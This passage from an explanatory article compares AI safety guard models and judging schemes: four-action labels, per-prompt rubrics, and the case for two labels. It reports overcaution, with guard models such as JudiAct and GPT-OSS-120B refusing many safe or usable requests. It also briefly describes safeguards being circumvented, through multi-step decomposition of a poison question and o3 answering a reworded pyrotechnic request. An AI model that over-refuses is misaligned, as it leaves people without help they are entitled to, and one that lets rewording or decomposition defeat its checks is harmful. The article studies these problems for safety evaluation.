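| Llama Guard 4 | 75.4% | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Shieldstral | 76.6% | 93.2% | 91.0% |
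| GuardReasoner-VL-Eco | 77.5% | 88.8% | 96.5% |
| JudiAct | 78.9% | 81.2% | 95.5% |

JudiAct had the best average but did worst of these on safe prompts, so middle actions don't by themselves prevent over-refusal. Some of the loss may come from the "review" message, which asks for more context. A real user could reply to it, but the conversation ends there in a single-turn benchmark. When JudiAct checked finished answers instead, its accuracy on XSTest's safe prompts was 92.4%, still below the other guard models.

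The trade-off was larger for instructions to carry out physical tasks, such as household jobs. When JudiAct checked finished answers, accuracy on unsafe tasks rose from 6% to 84%, but accuracy on safe tasks fell from 98% to 37%. Because He and colleagues didn't train a two-label version of JudiAct on the same data, it isn't clear how much the four actions contributed to the gains or the losses.

### A rubric for each prompt

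A team can write a rubric for each prompt that states what would make a reply unsafe, instead of adding labels. Li and colleagues, who built the scheme with 84 harm types, had a language model write a rubric for each of the 3,489 prompts in their benchmark, DiagSafe. Each rubric lists an average of 4.5 specific harms, with exemptions for each. A reply is unsafe if it matches at least one of these harms and no exemption applies. Eight yes-or-no questions determine a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3, on which a bare refusal gets 1.

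For the novelist, one harm might be "names a poison that standard tests miss", with an exemption for general forensic knowledge. The final safety label still has only two values, but the exemptions settle many cases that a rater might otherwise call borderline.

Li and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 236 responses. A language model called Hy3 agreed with the human labels on 95.34% of them when it had rubrics that applied the policy to each prompt, 87.29% with a general safety prompt, and 86.86% with the full definition of the relevant harm type. Applying the policy to the particular prompt therefore helped, but a more detailed policy didn't. Part of the gain may be specific to Hy3, which had also written the rubrics, since two other models reached only 89.41% and 90.25% with them.

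Qwen3Guard's labels matched people's on 87.29% of the responses under the strict mapping and 80.93% under the permissive one. The difference of 15 responses is about as large as the rubrics' advantage over a general prompt.

The usefulness score can help identify refusals that a safety score doesn't capture. GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low rates of unsafe answers, but its usefulness scores were mostly below 1.5, which suggests that it refused a lot. The score doesn't directly measure over-refusal, since nearly all the prompts are harmful. Rubrics are much easier to use in a benchmark than in a live filter. They average 4,060 characters, and a service would have to generate one for every new request before judging the reply.

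### The case for two labels

Two-label schemes still have advantages. Some of the evidence for more complicated schemes also shows that their middle actions are harder to learn. On requests, JudiAct's F1 was 83% for "allow" and 81% for "refuse", but 76% for "warn" and 61% for "review". On finished answers, its F1 for "review" fell to 46%. When He and colleagues merged the four actions into two, the average F1 for requests rose from 75% to 88%. Merging always removes some errors, but those errors don't matter if the service would treat the merged actions the same way.

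Two labels are also easier to audit than four. With two, the only possible mistakes are blocking something safe and allowing something unsafe, whereas four actions can be confused in twelve ways. To estimate the error rate for each correct label to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs up to about 385 items per label, or 770 for two labels and 1,540 for four. Rare labels require labeling many more items, because most random samples will have a different correct label. In JudiBench's test set, only 132 of the 2,903 answers have "review" as the correct action. At that rate, an auditor would have to label about 8,500 random answers to find 385 whose correct action is "review".

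A third advantage of two labels is that they leave fewer boundaries to exploit. Someone who can't get a full answer about poisons might settle for a general one, then ask more questions that each seem harmless and combine the replies. A strict filter could refuse the whole subject. But a single boundary can still be in the wrong place, and o3's answer about the pyrotechnic charge shows that rewording a request can be enough to cross it.

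Using two labels also makes accountability clearer, but only if the company publishes how it treats borderline cases. If a filter blocks the novelist under a written rule, she can appeal against that rule, and the company can say who approved it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a vague answer leaves out something she needed, because she may never learn that the assistant withheld it. If the company doesn't publish its treatment of borderline cases, "unsafe" could mean either that every rater condemned the prompt or that a developer chose to count borderline prompts as unsafe.

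A model that must either answer or refuse can still refuse helpfully. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If the boundary were strict, the novelist still wouldn't learn how a pathologist detects the poison, but she would know why the assistant had declined and what she could ask instead.
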